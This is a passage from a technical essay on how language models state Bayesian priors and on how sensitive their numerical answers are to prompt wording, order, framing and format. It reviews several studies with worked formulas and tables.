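where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. Coverage of 44% corresponds to $k \approx 3.4$, and coverage of 9% to $k \approx 17$. For "linear only", the root mean square of the three misses is about 9 widths, which corresponds to coverage of around 17%. (Real errors have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so these factors are rough.) By this measure, GPT-3.5-turbo's overconfidence was ordinary.

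However, overconfidence varies a lot between models and tasks. The next table gives the median distance from the stated centre to the true coefficient, measured in stated widths, for the named datasets in Zou and Liu's audit. If the widths were right and the errors were normally distributed, every entry would be about 0.67.

| Dataset | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.50 | 0.79 |
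| California, constructed coefficients | 0.95 | 2.82 |
| Random coefficients | 1.38 | 2.59 |
| Breast cancer | 2.00 | 4.59 |

Claude was slightly too cautious on diabetes and clearly overconfident on breast cancer. The corresponding median for "linear only" is 8.5, worse than any of these. A general tendency towards narrow widths makes GPT-3.5-turbo's answer less surprising, but it doesn't predict how narrow a particular answer will be. The tendency is also more a description than a cause, and nobody has shown why the widths are so small.

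### Does the word "linear" suggest a known answer?

The word "linear" probably doesn't explain the model's confidence. Zou and Liu also specified a linear regression in their prompt, and both of their models gave vague priors when the names were missing.

But their prompt uses "linear" only to name the analyst's method. The "linear only" description, "The target is linear in features", makes a claim about the world. In the sample prompt with the full equation, the words "The known relationship is" come just before the equation, and the system part instructs the model to use it. If Capstick and colleagues kept those words and replaced only the equation, the prompt given to GPT-3.5-turbo described the relationship as known but did not state it. Supplying a definite equation would be a natural response. No experiment has isolated this effect, so it remains a guess.

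### How to separate the explanations

The best current account combines two of the explanations. Stock numbers explain the centres fairly well, including the three correct signs, and the general tendency to state small widths explains much of the confidence. The lack of a way to decline cannot be the main cause, because GPT-3.5-turbo and both newer models gave vague priors even without being offered one. It may still contribute, since Gemini's signs alternated only when the prompt ruled out zero. The explanation that the prompt suggests a known relationship has the least evidence for or against it.

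Small changes to the "linear only" prompt would test each explanation separately.

| Change | Result to look for | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Allow 0 and 1 for features the model knows nothing about | The narrow priors disappear | No way to decline |
| List eight features instead of three | The signs keep alternating | Stock numbers |
| In the same format, ask about quantities the model does know | The widths are still about nine times too small | Small widths in general |
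| Remove the claim that the target is linear, and any mention of a known relationship | The widths grow | A suggested known answer |

One dataset's worth of GPT-3.5-turbo priors cost Capstick and colleagues about seven cents on average, so money is no obstacle.

It would also help to look at the model's probabilities for each possible reply, because a low temperature hides weak preferences. Suppose a model gives a plus sign a probability of 0.6 and a minus sign 0.4. At temperature $T$, it writes the plus sign with probability

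$$\frac{0.6^{1/T}}{0.6^{1/T} + 0.4^{1/T}}.$$

At the temperature of 0.1 that Capstick and colleagues used, this is about 98%. So a model that only slightly favors one sign could still give that sign in a hundred replies, and the same applies to its choice of width.

*What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a method that measures how strongly a model favours a positive over a negative association for each feature, before the model has written any number. The method uses the average preference over many paraphrases of the prompt as the centre of the prior, and the standard deviation across the paraphrases as its width. If a model told only that a relationship is linear turned out to favour the two directions almost equally, the centres it states would be filler.

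However, the method's widths might not be any better. GPT-3.5-turbo's written centres for the first two features varied by only about 0.1 between rewordings, so a width based on that variation would have been just as narrow as the one it gave. Preferences might vary more than the written numbers, but a model's answers can also be consistent when it has no information about the question.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the "linear only" test on a 2026 model. The closest evidence comes from Zou and Liu's anonymised prompts, which suggest that Claude Opus 4.7 would return the uninformative prior. That prediction is based on three replies per dataset to a single prompt, which did not state that the relationship was known.

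## Why can the same facts give different priors when written differently?

GPT-3.5-turbo stated better priors for the artificial task when the prompt contained the equation than when it contained three sentences about the features. The wording alone could explain this, because a network can respond differently to equivalent descriptions. But the two descriptions may also differ in content, so the first step is to check whether they give the same information.

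### Are the two descriptions equivalent?

Capstick and colleagues print the sentences on their project page. They begin with "The known relationship is", the same words that introduce the equation, and call the target "a linear combination of the features". Then comes a clause for each feature, for example that the target decreases by 1 when feature 1 increases by 1. (The one-effect and two-effect descriptions open the same way, so "linear only" probably did too. That makes it a little more likely that GPT-3.5-turbo sounded sure because the prompt called the relationship known.)

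Both versions settle the three coefficients. They may differ on the intercept, the constant $b_0$ that a linear model adds to the sum. In strict usage a linear combination has no constant, so the intercept is zero either way. Many people use the phrase loosely, though, and on a loose reading the sentences also fit

$$\text{target} = 5 + 2x_1 - x_2 + x_3.$$

Only the equation rules out an intercept. This difference seems unlikely to affect the stated priors, because the request asks for a mean and a standard deviation for each feature and the reply has no place for an intercept.

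The sentences also leave out the condition that the other features stay the same. Suppose a rise of 1 in feature 0 usually came with a rise of 0.5 in feature 1. The target would then rise by $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$ on average, and a reader could take "the target increases by 2" to mean the coefficient or, wrongly, this average. In this task the two numbers are equal because the features vary independently. Nothing in the prompt shows that they do, but the words "linear combination" strongly suggest the coefficient.

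### What does "increases by 1" mean?

The sample prompt for the full equation says that all the values have been standardised. If that includes the features, an increase of 1 could mean one original unit or one standard deviation. For a feature spread evenly from −5 to 5, the standard deviation is $10/\sqrt{12} \approx 2.89$, so the two readings give very different coefficients. "All the values" could also include the target, which gives a third reading.

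| Reading | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stated effects apply to the values as the analyst has them | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| They apply to original units, and the analyst standardised the features afterwards | 5.77 | −2.89 | 2.89 |
| The same, and the analyst standardised the target too | 0.82 | −0.41 | 0.41 |

On the project page, the features come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so one original unit equals one standard deviation and the first two readings agree. But the prompt does not mention this distribution, so it could still have been ambiguous to the model.

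The prompts with the three sentences probably also included the sentence about standardisation. The shared opening words suggest that Capstick and colleagues used one template and changed the part describing the relationship. The project page shows only that part for these descriptions.

Even so, units are a weak explanation for the gap, because "2 × feature 0" in the equation also depends on what feature 0 is measured in. For units to explain the gap, the phrase "increases by 1" would have to suggest them more strongly than a multiplication sign does. It might, since textbooks often explain a coefficient as the effect of one more year or one more kilogram. If it did, the stated centres would shift from 2 towards 5.77 or 0.82. With the equation, GPT-3.5-turbo's centres were close to 2, −1 and 1, so it apparently copied the numbers and ignored the sentence about standardisation.

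### From a sentence to a signed number

The coefficients are easy to copy from the equation. Apart from the feature labels, they are its only three numbers, and each appears with its sign directly before its feature.

The sentences contain six numbers, and three of them are the size of the change in a feature. To get the coefficient of feature 1, a reader has to pick out the change in the target, notice the word "decreases", turn it into a minus sign and divide by the change in the feature:

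$$b_2 = \frac{-1}{+1} = -1.$$

This is trivial for a person and was probably easy for GPT-3.5-turbo too. But the prompt allowed only JSON, so the model couldn't write out the steps, and it had to do this three times in one reply. An occasional mistake, or a slightly wider prior to allow for one, would be enough to make the results for the sentences worse.

The mistake could also have happened earlier, when a language model reworded the prompt. That model would probably copy an equation unchanged but rephrase sentences. It might change "decreases by 1" to "moves by one unit" and lose the sign.

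One such mistake would matter because each user part appears in ten of the 100 prompts. Suppose those ten replies gave feature 1 a centre of +1 while the other ninety gave −1, all with a width of 0.1. With equal weights, the mixture's centre would be −0.8 and its width

$$\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 2^2} \approx 0.61,$$

six times the width of each reply. A few rows of data would soon favour the correct peak, so the damage would be greatest when data are scarce.

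Reading the reworded prompts would show whether any had lost a sign. Capstick and colleagues could also try a prompt with sentences such as "the coefficient of feature 1 is −1", which keeps the prose but removes the translation. If that prompt did as well as the equation, the translation would be the likely cause. My guess is that the translation and the rewording both contributed, but no published test separates their effects.

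### How can a network respond differently to equivalent prompts?

Two descriptions with the same meaning are still different inputs to a language model, because the model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a long list of numbers, then transforms these lists through a series of layers. After the last layer, the list for the prompt's final token determines the probability of every possible next token. This arithmetic doesn't guarantee that two prompts with the same meaning will produce the same probabilities. Training may bring the probabilities close together, but how close has to be measured.

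Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, did this for eleven small open models. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the internal representations of two equivalent prompts at some layer, and $\Delta h = h_1 - h_0$ the difference between them. Let $\pi(y \mid h)$ be the probability of the next token $y$. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the network by a straight line near $h_0$, which gives

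$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^\top \Delta h.$$

The gradient $\nabla_h \log \pi$ records how fast the log probability changes when each number in the representation changes. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then puts a limit on the right-hand side:

$$|\Delta \log \pi| \le \lVert \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta h \rVert,$$

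where the double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers. If the product on the right were close to zero, the two prompts would have to give nearly the same probability. So a network could become insensitive to wording by pulling equivalent prompts together as it processes them, which would make $\lVert \Delta h \rVert$ small.

Liu and Chu found the opposite when they put 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests into twelve templates, which differ in phrases such as "Please answer the following question". In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank too slowly to offset this, so the bound rose, as it did in the other models and on the other tests. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, whose layers mostly move pictures of the same kind of object closer together.

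The comparison with the image classifier is unreliable. For the classifier, Liu and Chu scaled every representation to length 1, so no distance could exceed 2. They did not do this for the language models, since a distance of 70 would then be impossible. Representations in a language model tend to get longer from layer to layer, and two representations that keep the same angle between them move apart as they lengthen. Some of the drift may therefore come from this added length rather than from growing disagreement.

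A large bound also does not prove a large difference. Take a gradient of (0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5, and a difference of (4, −3), with length 5. The bound is 2.5, but the actual change is

$$0.3 \times 4 + 0.4 \times (-3) = 0.$$

The log probability would change by the full 2.5 only if the difference pointed in the same direction as the gradient, as (3, 4) does. Real representations contain thousands of numbers. With 3,000, a difference in a random direction typically changes the log probability by about 1/55 of the bound. The expansion is also reliable only for small differences, and 70 may be too large.

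There is some evidence that the bound is still informative. Liu and Chu compared its average over the layers with an existing sensitivity score, which measures how often switching between two templates changes whether the model answers a question correctly. If a model answers a question correctly with nine of the twelve templates, the result differs in 27 of the 66 pairs of templates, so the question scores 0.41. Within each family, models with a higher average bound also had a higher sensitivity score, but each family has only two or three models.

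Templates that look equivalent can cue different next tokens. Some end with the word "Answer:", which makes a letter the natural next token, while others stop after the last option, where a line break would be just as natural. Part of the measured sensitivity is therefore a reasonable response to a different cue. This may also help explain another of Liu and Chu's results, that in most of the models the template influenced the next token's score more than the question did.

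### Which rewordings move the representation most?

Liu and Chu also made small changes to a single prompt and measured how far each one moved the representation. Typing errors usually moved it furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, and then by replacing one to three words with synonyms. This order makes sense if the tokens matter more than the meaning, because a typing error can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Changing the order of many tokens moved the representation further than shifting a few. (The main text and the appendix disagree on whether reordering has a larger effect than swapping one word.)

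Replacing three sentences with an equation is a bigger change than any of these, since almost no tokens stay in place. It would therefore probably produce a large $\lVert \Delta h \rVert$, though Liu and Chu did not test anything like it.

### Swapping internal states

The bound only describes what could happen, so Liu and Chu also intervened in a model's computation directly. They ran the model on one prompt up to a chosen layer, replaced its representation with the one from an equivalent prompt, and ran the remaining layers. They compared the result with an ordinary run on the second prompt. For Qwen1.5 4B on one of the tests, the log probability of the correct answer changed as follows.

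| Where they overwrote the representation | Average gap in log probability | As a ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.49 | 12 |
| A quarter of the way through | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Three quarters | 0.73 | 2.1 |

All eleven models showed the same pattern on all four tests. Liu and Chu conclude that the distance between the representations causes the sensitivity.

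The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. Overwriting replaces part of the first prompt's computation with the second's, so the output is bound to move towards the second prompt's output. The later this happens, the less of the first prompt's influence is left. If the overwriting had replaced everything, the gap would have been exactly zero, because the remaining layers are the same. The result confirms that wording affects the answer through these representations, but it doesn't show that their distance matters more than their direction. Overwriting also isn't a practical remedy, because someone would have to decide which prompt is right.

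### Tracing a change of opinion

Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, used the same kind of intervention with more carefully controlled rewordings. They took 239 political statements, such as one that event organisers should be able to ask for a vaccination certificate, and asked four models how far they agreed on a scale from 1 to 7. The models were Gemma 3 and Qwen3 in a small and a larger version, from 4 to 14 billion parameters. Then they rewrote the statements in six ways. Two of these reverse the meaning, by adding "not" or using an opposite. The other four are meant to preserve it:

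- switching between active and passive
- "it is the certificate that organisers should be able to request"
- "what organisers should be able to request is a certificate"
- "make a request for" instead of "request"

Each version was sampled 30 times to separate the effect of wording from chance. In Gemma 3 12B, rewrites that preserved the meaning moved the average answer by roughly 0.5 to 0.9 points, compared with about 0.3 points for resampling the same prompt. The wording "make a request for" had the smallest effect, and "it is the certificate that" had the largest.

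The larger effect may be partly justified, because "It is the certificate that they should be able to request" suggests that they should not be able to request other things. A careful person might agree with the plain statement but hesitate over this one. As with the intercept in the equation, two sentences can share their main content but differ in smaller details.

To find out where the shift occurs, Huang and colleagues ran a model on the original statement and saved its internal activity. They then ran it on the rewritten statement and inserted a piece of the saved activity at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer. If $d$ is the distance between the two original distributions of answers and $d'$ is the distance that remains after the swap, the restoration score is

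$$R = \frac{d - d'}{d}.$$

For example, if a rewrite moves a model's answer from 6 to 4 and the swap brings it back to an even mix of 5 and 6, then $d = 2$, $d' = 0.5$ and $R = 0.75$. A score of 1 means the swap fully restores the original answer.

Swapping the full output of a middle or later layer restored the original answer best. Swapping only one component of a layer did much less, and in the larger models it mostly moved answers towards neutral. The pattern looked similar for all the rewrites analysed, so different changes of wording seem to affect the answer through much the same process.

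However, most of this evidence comes from rewrites that reverse the meaning. Huang and colleagues left out any type of rewrite that rarely changed which side a model took, because there were too few changes to trace. For the two larger models, this left only the two types that reverse the meaning. The results for rewordings that preserve meaning come from the two 4-billion-parameter models, and those for Qwen3 4B cover only one type of rewording.

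The late layers also have a built-in advantage because the final layer's output at the last position fully determines the next token, so swapping it must restore the answer completely. The method shows where a swap is enough to undo the effect of wording, but Huang and colleagues note that the effect may originate elsewhere.

### Framing and salience

These interventions locate a difference but don't explain why a wording pushes a model in a particular direction. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) try to describe the direction with ideas from cognitive semantics, a branch of linguistics about how phrasing affects what people picture. The ideas are frame (the standard by which the reader judges the input), salience (how prominent a piece of information is) and construal (what kind of task the reader takes the input to be). The researchers tested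 each idea by changing the instruction and keeping the input fixed, using three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters.

| Idea | Task | One result |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither | With a prompt focused on contradiction, Qwen3 4B recognised 97% of contradictions, up from 81% |
| Salience | Check claims against a set of evidence sentences | With a prompt focused on refuting evidence, Mistral 7B recognised 30% of refuted claims, up from 11%, but only 38% of supported ones, down from 71% |
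| Construal | Answer questions that require several facts | Prompts that matched the type of question did no better than a direct question in any model |

The ideas at least describe the equation case well. The coefficients stand out in an equation, while the sentences draw attention to changes in the features and the target. The task also looks like copying numbers when it is written as an equation, and like a word problem when it is written in sentences. This second difference is one of construal, which had the weakest effects of the three.

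But a prompt that tells a model to look for contradictions is a different instruction, so it should change the answer. The experiments show that models respond to emphasis, but not that two versions of the same request produce different emphasis. Kim and colleagues also used only a few handwritten prompts, and they acknowledge that separating the idea behind a prompt from its exact words would require testing many paraphrases of each.

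### How much of this applies to the equation?

The three studies show that in small models, equivalent prompts can have different internal representations, and that these differences can affect the answer. None of the studies asked a model for a prior, compared an equation with sentences, or used GPT-3.5-turbo, but it is reasonable to infer that something similar happened in that model. This would not explain why the equation gave a better prior rather than just a different one. The bound doesn't explain this either, because it limits the size of a change without predicting which wording will be more accurate. The account based on copying and translation does make that prediction, but it has not been tested.

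Applying these results to a stated prior also requires an inference, because the studies by Liu and Chu and by Huang and colleagues look at only the first token of the answer. A prior in JSON starts with a bracket however the task is worded, and the numbers come later. To change the prior, the wording has to affect the tokens that make up those numbers, such as a minus sign.

The effect is larger when the model's options at that point have similar probabilities. Suppose one wording gives the minus sign a probability of 0.55 and another gives it 0.45, with a plus sign as the only alternative. At a temperature of 0.1, which exaggerates small differences in probability, the model would write the minus sign 88% of the time with the first wording and 12% with the second. If the minus sign instead started at 99.8%, a change in wording that cut its odds by a factor of 12, the average ratio in the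 table for Qwen1.5, would still leave its probability at about 98%, and at the same temperature the model would write it practically every time. Wording should therefore matter most for numbers that the prompt leaves open. The three sentences leave nothing open to a reader who translates them correctly, which may be why the gap between them and the equation was small compared with the gain from the first fact.

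Tracing the effect directly would require a model with public weights, because nobody outside OpenAI can swap the internal states of GPT-3.5-turbo. A researcher would first have to find an open model that also gives better priors for the equation than for the sentences. They could then give the model both prompts, each followed by the start of the JSON reply up to the mean for feature 1, and copy internal states at that point from the equation prompt to the sentence prompt. If copying the state at some layer changed a wrong answer to −1, or made a low-probability −1 more likely, that layer would show how far into the network the two descriptions still differed.

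## How far do stated beliefs move when only the wording changes?

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A change of wording therefore counts as having an effect only if it moves the answer further than repeating the same prompt would. Huang and colleagues included this baseline when they rewrote political statements, but many studies leave it out or report it in a form that is hard to compare.

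### How much difference does repetition make?

Suppose a model's answers to wording A scatter around their average with standard deviation $s_A$, and its answers to wording B with standard deviation $s_B$. Let $b$ be the gap between the two averages. If the answers are independent, the root mean square difference $D$ between one answer to A and one answer to B satisfies

$$D^2 = b^2 + s_A^2 + s_B^2.$$

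Only $b$ is an effect of wording. Even when $b$ is zero, answers to two wordings with the same scatter $s$ typically differ by $\sqrt{2}\,s$, or about $1.41s$. For example, if a model's probabilities scatter by 0.10, two answers to the same prompt typically differ by 0.14, so a difference of that size between two wordings would be no evidence that the wording matters.

At temperature 0, answers to the same prompt vary very little, so almost any difference between wordings is larger than that variation, even if it comes from a slight change in the model's preferences.

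### A notice about scoring

Yamin and colleagues tested one change to the prompts they used to ask for the probability of a diagnosis. They added a notice at the start that the estimate would be scored by its squared difference from the true outcome, and left the rest of the prompt the same.

This notice should not affect an honest answer. If a condition has probability $p$ and the model states $q$, the expected squared error is

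$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2,$$

which is smallest when $q = p$. (A notice about absolute error would be different, because the best-scoring answer is then 0 or 1 unless $p$ is exactly one half.)

Each model answered both prompts five times for 200 cases in each of four medical tasks. The table shows averages over the tasks. Its last column is the difference expected from repetition alone, according to the formula above.

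| Model | Scatter of repeated answers | Difference between prompts | Expected from repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0.126 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 0.110 | 0.108 | 0.156 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.091 | 0.095 | 0.128 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.097 | 0.218 | 0.136 |
| All four | 0.097 | 0.123 | 0.136 |

The overall difference of 0.123 is slightly smaller than repetition alone would produce, and only Llama shows a clear effect. The difference can't be compared directly with the scatter of 0.097, because the scatter is the distance of one answer from an average, while the difference is the distance between two answers, each with its own scatter.

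Even the corrected comparison is rough. According to the formula, the difference between prompts cannot be smaller than the scatter within one of them, yet for GPT-5 at high effort it was smaller on all four tasks. Perhaps the paired answers were not independent, or perhaps Yamin and colleagues, who give a formula only for the difference, calculated the scatter on a different basis.

Llama's result is too large for this to matter. On the diabetes task its repeated answers scattered by 0.040, while the two prompts differed by 0.252. If both prompts had the same scatter, then

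$$b = \sqrt{0.252^2 - 2 \times 0.040^2} \approx 0.25.$$

So a notice that should have changed nothing typically moved Llama's probability of diabetes by 25 percentage points.

### Rewording a request for a number

Zou and Liu tested rewordings on complete priors for regression coefficients, which is closer to how an analyst would use AutoElicit. They tried five rewordings and three temperatures with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and measured each prior's distance from the true coefficients.

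| Task | Displacement across the test | Displacement of a prior centred at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Californian housing | 1.10 to 1.29 | about 1.5 |
| Diabetes | 0.65 to 0.76 | about 0.85 |

Every wording gave a prior that was closer to the truth than the uninformative one, but none was close to the truth. On Californian housing, the best wording reduced the distance from zero to the truth by about a quarter, and the worst by about a seventh. Choosing a better wording would have improved the prior only a little.

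The diabetes range, 0.11 across the whole test, is also small compared with the uncertainty about the true coefficients. Zou and Liu had to estimate these from 442 patients, and they put the resulting uncertainty in one displacement at ±0.26.

Displacement does not distinguish between two priors that are equally far from the truth in opposite directions. The errors here were about as similar between rewordings as between repeated answers to one prompt, so that did not happen. Rewording this request therefore seems to have changed the centres of the priors little more than asking again did.

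Smaller models' answers change more with wording, even on plain factual questions. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (October 2025), Lehmann, Lee and colleagues asked ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters for quantities such as the length of a river or the height of a building. They worded each question three ways. The models always chose the most likely next word, so random sampling did not cause the differences.

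For each question, Lehmann and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the three answers by their mean. Answers of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 would score about 0.41, and identical answers would score 0. The scores generally fell as the models got larger.

The measure sometimes overstates the effect of wording. It counts a missing number as 0, so two answers of 1,000 and one reply without a number score 0.71. The three questions are also not always equivalent. For stadiums, two ask about seats and the third asks how many spectators the stadium can accommodate, which differs if there is standing room.

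### Moving the evidence

Reordering a prompt can change a model's probabilities even when rephrasing it does not. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) compared the effects of reordering and rephrasing on an artificial task with three possible states of the world, where the correct probability of each state was known exactly. The models had to answer with one of three codes. Dixon measured the probability of each code and converted these into probabilities of the states, rather than asking the models to write their probabilities.

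Dixon tested 24 scenarios twice with each model. One version of the prompt paraphrased the text, and another put the evidence before the definitions of the states without changing the information. Dixon had decided in advance how far the resulting distribution could move and still count as the same.

| Change | GPT-4.1-mini within the margin | GPT-4o-mini within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 93.8% | 100% |
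| Evidence before definitions | 70.8% | 81.3% |

With 48 comparisons per model, the paraphrase moved answers by more than the margin three times in total, and the new order did so 23 times. Random variation probably doesn't explain this gap, because differences between repeated answers made up less than 2% of the squared error for both models in Dixon's main experiment. But 24 scenarios is a small sample, and both models come from the same company.

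A plausible explanation is that these models process text from left to right. The model's representation of the evidence can therefore reflect the definitions of the states it has to distinguish only if those definitions come first. Dixon did not test this explanation.

Dixon also measured how far irrelevant text moved the answer, using 12 scenarios per model. The measure was total variation, the largest difference in any event's probability between two distributions. An irrelevant administrative sentence moved the code probabilities by 0.047 in GPT-4.1-mini and 0.072 in GPT-4o-mini. Replacing one piece of evidence with a contradictory value moved them by 0.174 and 0.258, respectively. The irrelevant sentence had more than a quarter of the effect of contradictory evidence in both models, although the estimates are uncertain.

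Order also affects direct comparisons. When Lehmann and colleagues asked models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, the order of the two names influenced the answer more than their fame did. The smallest Qwen3 model was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model tended to choose. In most of the small and medium-sized models, order mattered more than whether the model's own numerical estimates pointed to the right answer.

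The clearest case for priors is Gemini's fixed pattern of signs when it had no feature names and could not answer zero. The signs depended on each feature's position in the list, so reordering the features would have reversed many of them. None of these studies shuffled a list of named features, where the model's knowledge of the features might matter more than their position.

### Chance of success or chance of failure

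A 20% chance of success is the same as an 80% chance of not succeeding, but models treat the two descriptions differently. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (October 2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues wrote 240 scenarios about decisions in medicine, finance, careers and consumer law. Seven models recommended for or against an action, or answered "uncertain", and rated the action's risk from 1 to 5. The prompt stated the probability, so the models did not have to estimate it.

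Describing the chance of failure instead of success raised the risk rating by 0.285 on average. The effect was largest when success was unlikely.

| Gain wording | Loss wording | Mean increase in rated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of success | 80% chance of not succeeding | 0.535 |
| 40% chance of success | 60% chance of not succeeding | 0.287 |
| 60% chance of success | 40% chance of not succeeding | 0.209 |
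| 80% chance of success | 20% chance of not succeeding | 0.109 |

The shift may occur because the models respond to the size of the number next to the bad outcome, which is large in "80% chance of not succeeding" and small in "20% chance of not succeeding." The average shift of 0.535 is about an eighth of the scale's range.

The recommendation changed in 32.4% of cases, nearly always to or from "uncertain". It switched between yes and no in only 0.6% of cases. The models also rated their confidence 0.35 points higher on average under the loss wording.

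Zhang and colleagues compared the effect of framing with the variation between repeated answers. They asked three of the models each question three times, using 32 scenarios rewritten in a conversational style. Answers to different framings disagreed in 34.3% of comparisons, and repeated answers to the same framing disagreed in 7.1%. Both figures are rates of disagreement between pairs of answers, so this comparison avoids the problem with Yamin and colleagues' figures. The effect of framing varied widely between models. In comparisons of answers from the same round of repeats, GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation in 56.5% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 32.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 14.1%.

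Such a change can be reasonable in ordinary conversation, where people often choose a description to make a point. A doctor who mentions only the failure rate, for example, may be hinting that the treatment is a bad idea, and a model that takes the hint into account is responding to real information. In these scenarios, however, a template supplied the framing, and a user would not expect it to affect the advice.

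Stating both probabilities nearly removed the effect. Recommendations then differed between framings in 6.7% of cases, about the same as the repetition rate, and the average difference in rated risk fell to −0.01. An instruction to consider the underlying probabilities helped less, and 22.8% of recommendations still differed. People can therefore avoid much of the problem by including both probabilities when they describe a task to a model.

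### Roles and answer formats

In early work on stated priors, Selby and colleagues tried different role-play prompts. OpenEstimate, a set of 178 estimation questions by Renda and colleagues, includes a more systematic test of varying the model's role.

Renda and colleagues calculated most of the answers from random subgroups of large datasets to prevent a model from recalling them. A question might ask for the average weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level. Each subgroup's average had to differ noticeably from the average for the whole dataset, so that a model could not do well by ignoring the criteria that defined the subgroup.

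The main result is that the centre of a stated prior was roughly as accurate as the average of five people, companies or jobs drawn at random from the subgroup. If weights in a subgroup have a standard deviation of 20 kg, an average of five typically misses the subgroup's true mean by $20/\sqrt{5} \approx 9$ kg. The results for OpenAI's o4-mini show how much this accuracy varied by subject.

| Subject | Prior closer to the truth than five observations | Prior plus five observations closer than a vague prior plus the same five |
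|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 37% | 71% |
| Company funding | 51% | 70% |
| Health | 74% | 70% |

Even for salaries, where the prior alone usually did worse than five observations, adding it to the data usually improved the estimate, since a prior can still contain information that those observations lack.

Renda and colleagues then varied the system prompt, the temperature or reasoning effort, and the answer format, using o4-mini and GPT-4o. The models had to give the parameters of a distribution directly, five quantiles, or a mean and a standard deviation. None of the changes substantially affected accuracy or calibration. This is good evidence of stability, especially since the prompts differed in more than the numbers they requested. The quantile prompt, which included three worked examples and a long list of points to consider, was much longer than the direct prompt.

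A larger change of format can affect a model's accuracy. Dixon asked a model to classify 200 short market reports into four categories, such as "Risk-on" and "Unsure". The model chose the right category for 88.5% of the reports when its choice was based on the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. When it had to write its probabilities as numbers, accuracy fell to 81.5%. The 95% interval for this drop is 1 to 13 percentage points, so its size is uncertain.

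### Forecasts that moved without improving

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (June 2025), Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues tested 38 prompts on 100 yes-or-no questions about future events. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The control prompt asked only for a probability, and the others added an instruction or changed how the model should approach the question.

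They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, and the four models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227. The table shows some of the prompts. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement.

| Added instruction | Average distance from 50%, in percentage points | Change in Brier score |
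|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 13.4 | |
| Reread the question | 13.3 | −0.005 |
| Paraphrase the question | 16.5 | −0.008 |
| Take the role of an expert forecaster | 17.1 | −0.001 |
| Reason step by step | 17.2 | −0.011 |
| Propose, evaluate and select | 17.5 | +0.033 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | 19.9 | +0.030 |

The forecaster role made the answers more decisive without making them more accurate. Only two of the 37 added instructions had a statistically significant effect on the score, and both made it worse. One was the request to use Bayesian reasoning, which also produced the boldest forecasts. A second study added longer prompts and two reasoning models, and again no prompt reliably improved accuracy.

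Many of these instructions change what the model has to do, so they are not strictly rewordings. Schoenegger and colleagues ran each prompt only once per question, at a temperature of 0, and did not measure how much the answers varied when a prompt was repeated. The table shows that instructions can change how bold a model's forecasts are, but it does not isolate the effect of wording.

### Why can accuracy stay flat while answers move?

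An average score can stay almost the same even when every individual answer changes. Suppose a new wording moves a forecast from $p$ to $p + d$, and the outcome is $o$. The squared error changes by

$$(p+d-o)^2 - (p-o)^2 = 2d(p-o) + d^2.$$

The first term is positive when the forecast moves away from the outcome and negative when it moves towards it. If the shifts are unrelated to the errors, this term averages to zero over many questions and only $d^2$ remains. Moving every forecast by 10 percentage points in random directions would therefore raise the Brier score by just 0.01.

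A wording could move every forecast by 10 points and still appear in Schoenegger and colleagues' results as having no effect on accuracy. The largest rise among their prompts without a significant effect was 0.011.

The same reasoning applies to estimates of quantities. Let two wordings produce answers with the same root mean square error $e$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors. If neither wording is biased upwards or downwards, the answers differ from each other by

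$$e\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

When two wordings are equally accurate, the difference between their answers depends on how correlated their errors are. At a correlation of 0.99, the difference is typically only 14% of the error, while at 0.5 the answers are typically as far from each other as they are from the truth.

The stability that Renda and colleagues found is therefore most useful to someone who asks many questions and cares about average quality. An analyst estimating one set of coefficients for a single dataset could still reach different conclusions from two equally accurate wordings, for instance about whether a feature has a positive or negative effect.

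### Which changes matter most?

Framing has the best-supported effect. Changing it altered the models' advice almost five times as often as repeating the same prompt did, and it affected recent models as well as old ones. Order has the next-best support, though the evidence is thinner. Presenting the same facts in a different order changed the answers of two small commercial models much more often than paraphrasing did. Ordinary rewording changed the stronger models' answers little more than repeating the prompt did, but it had a large effect on Llama 4 Scout. Roles and answer formats made the least difference to average quality, except that it mattered whether the answer came from the number the model wrote or from its underlying probabilities.

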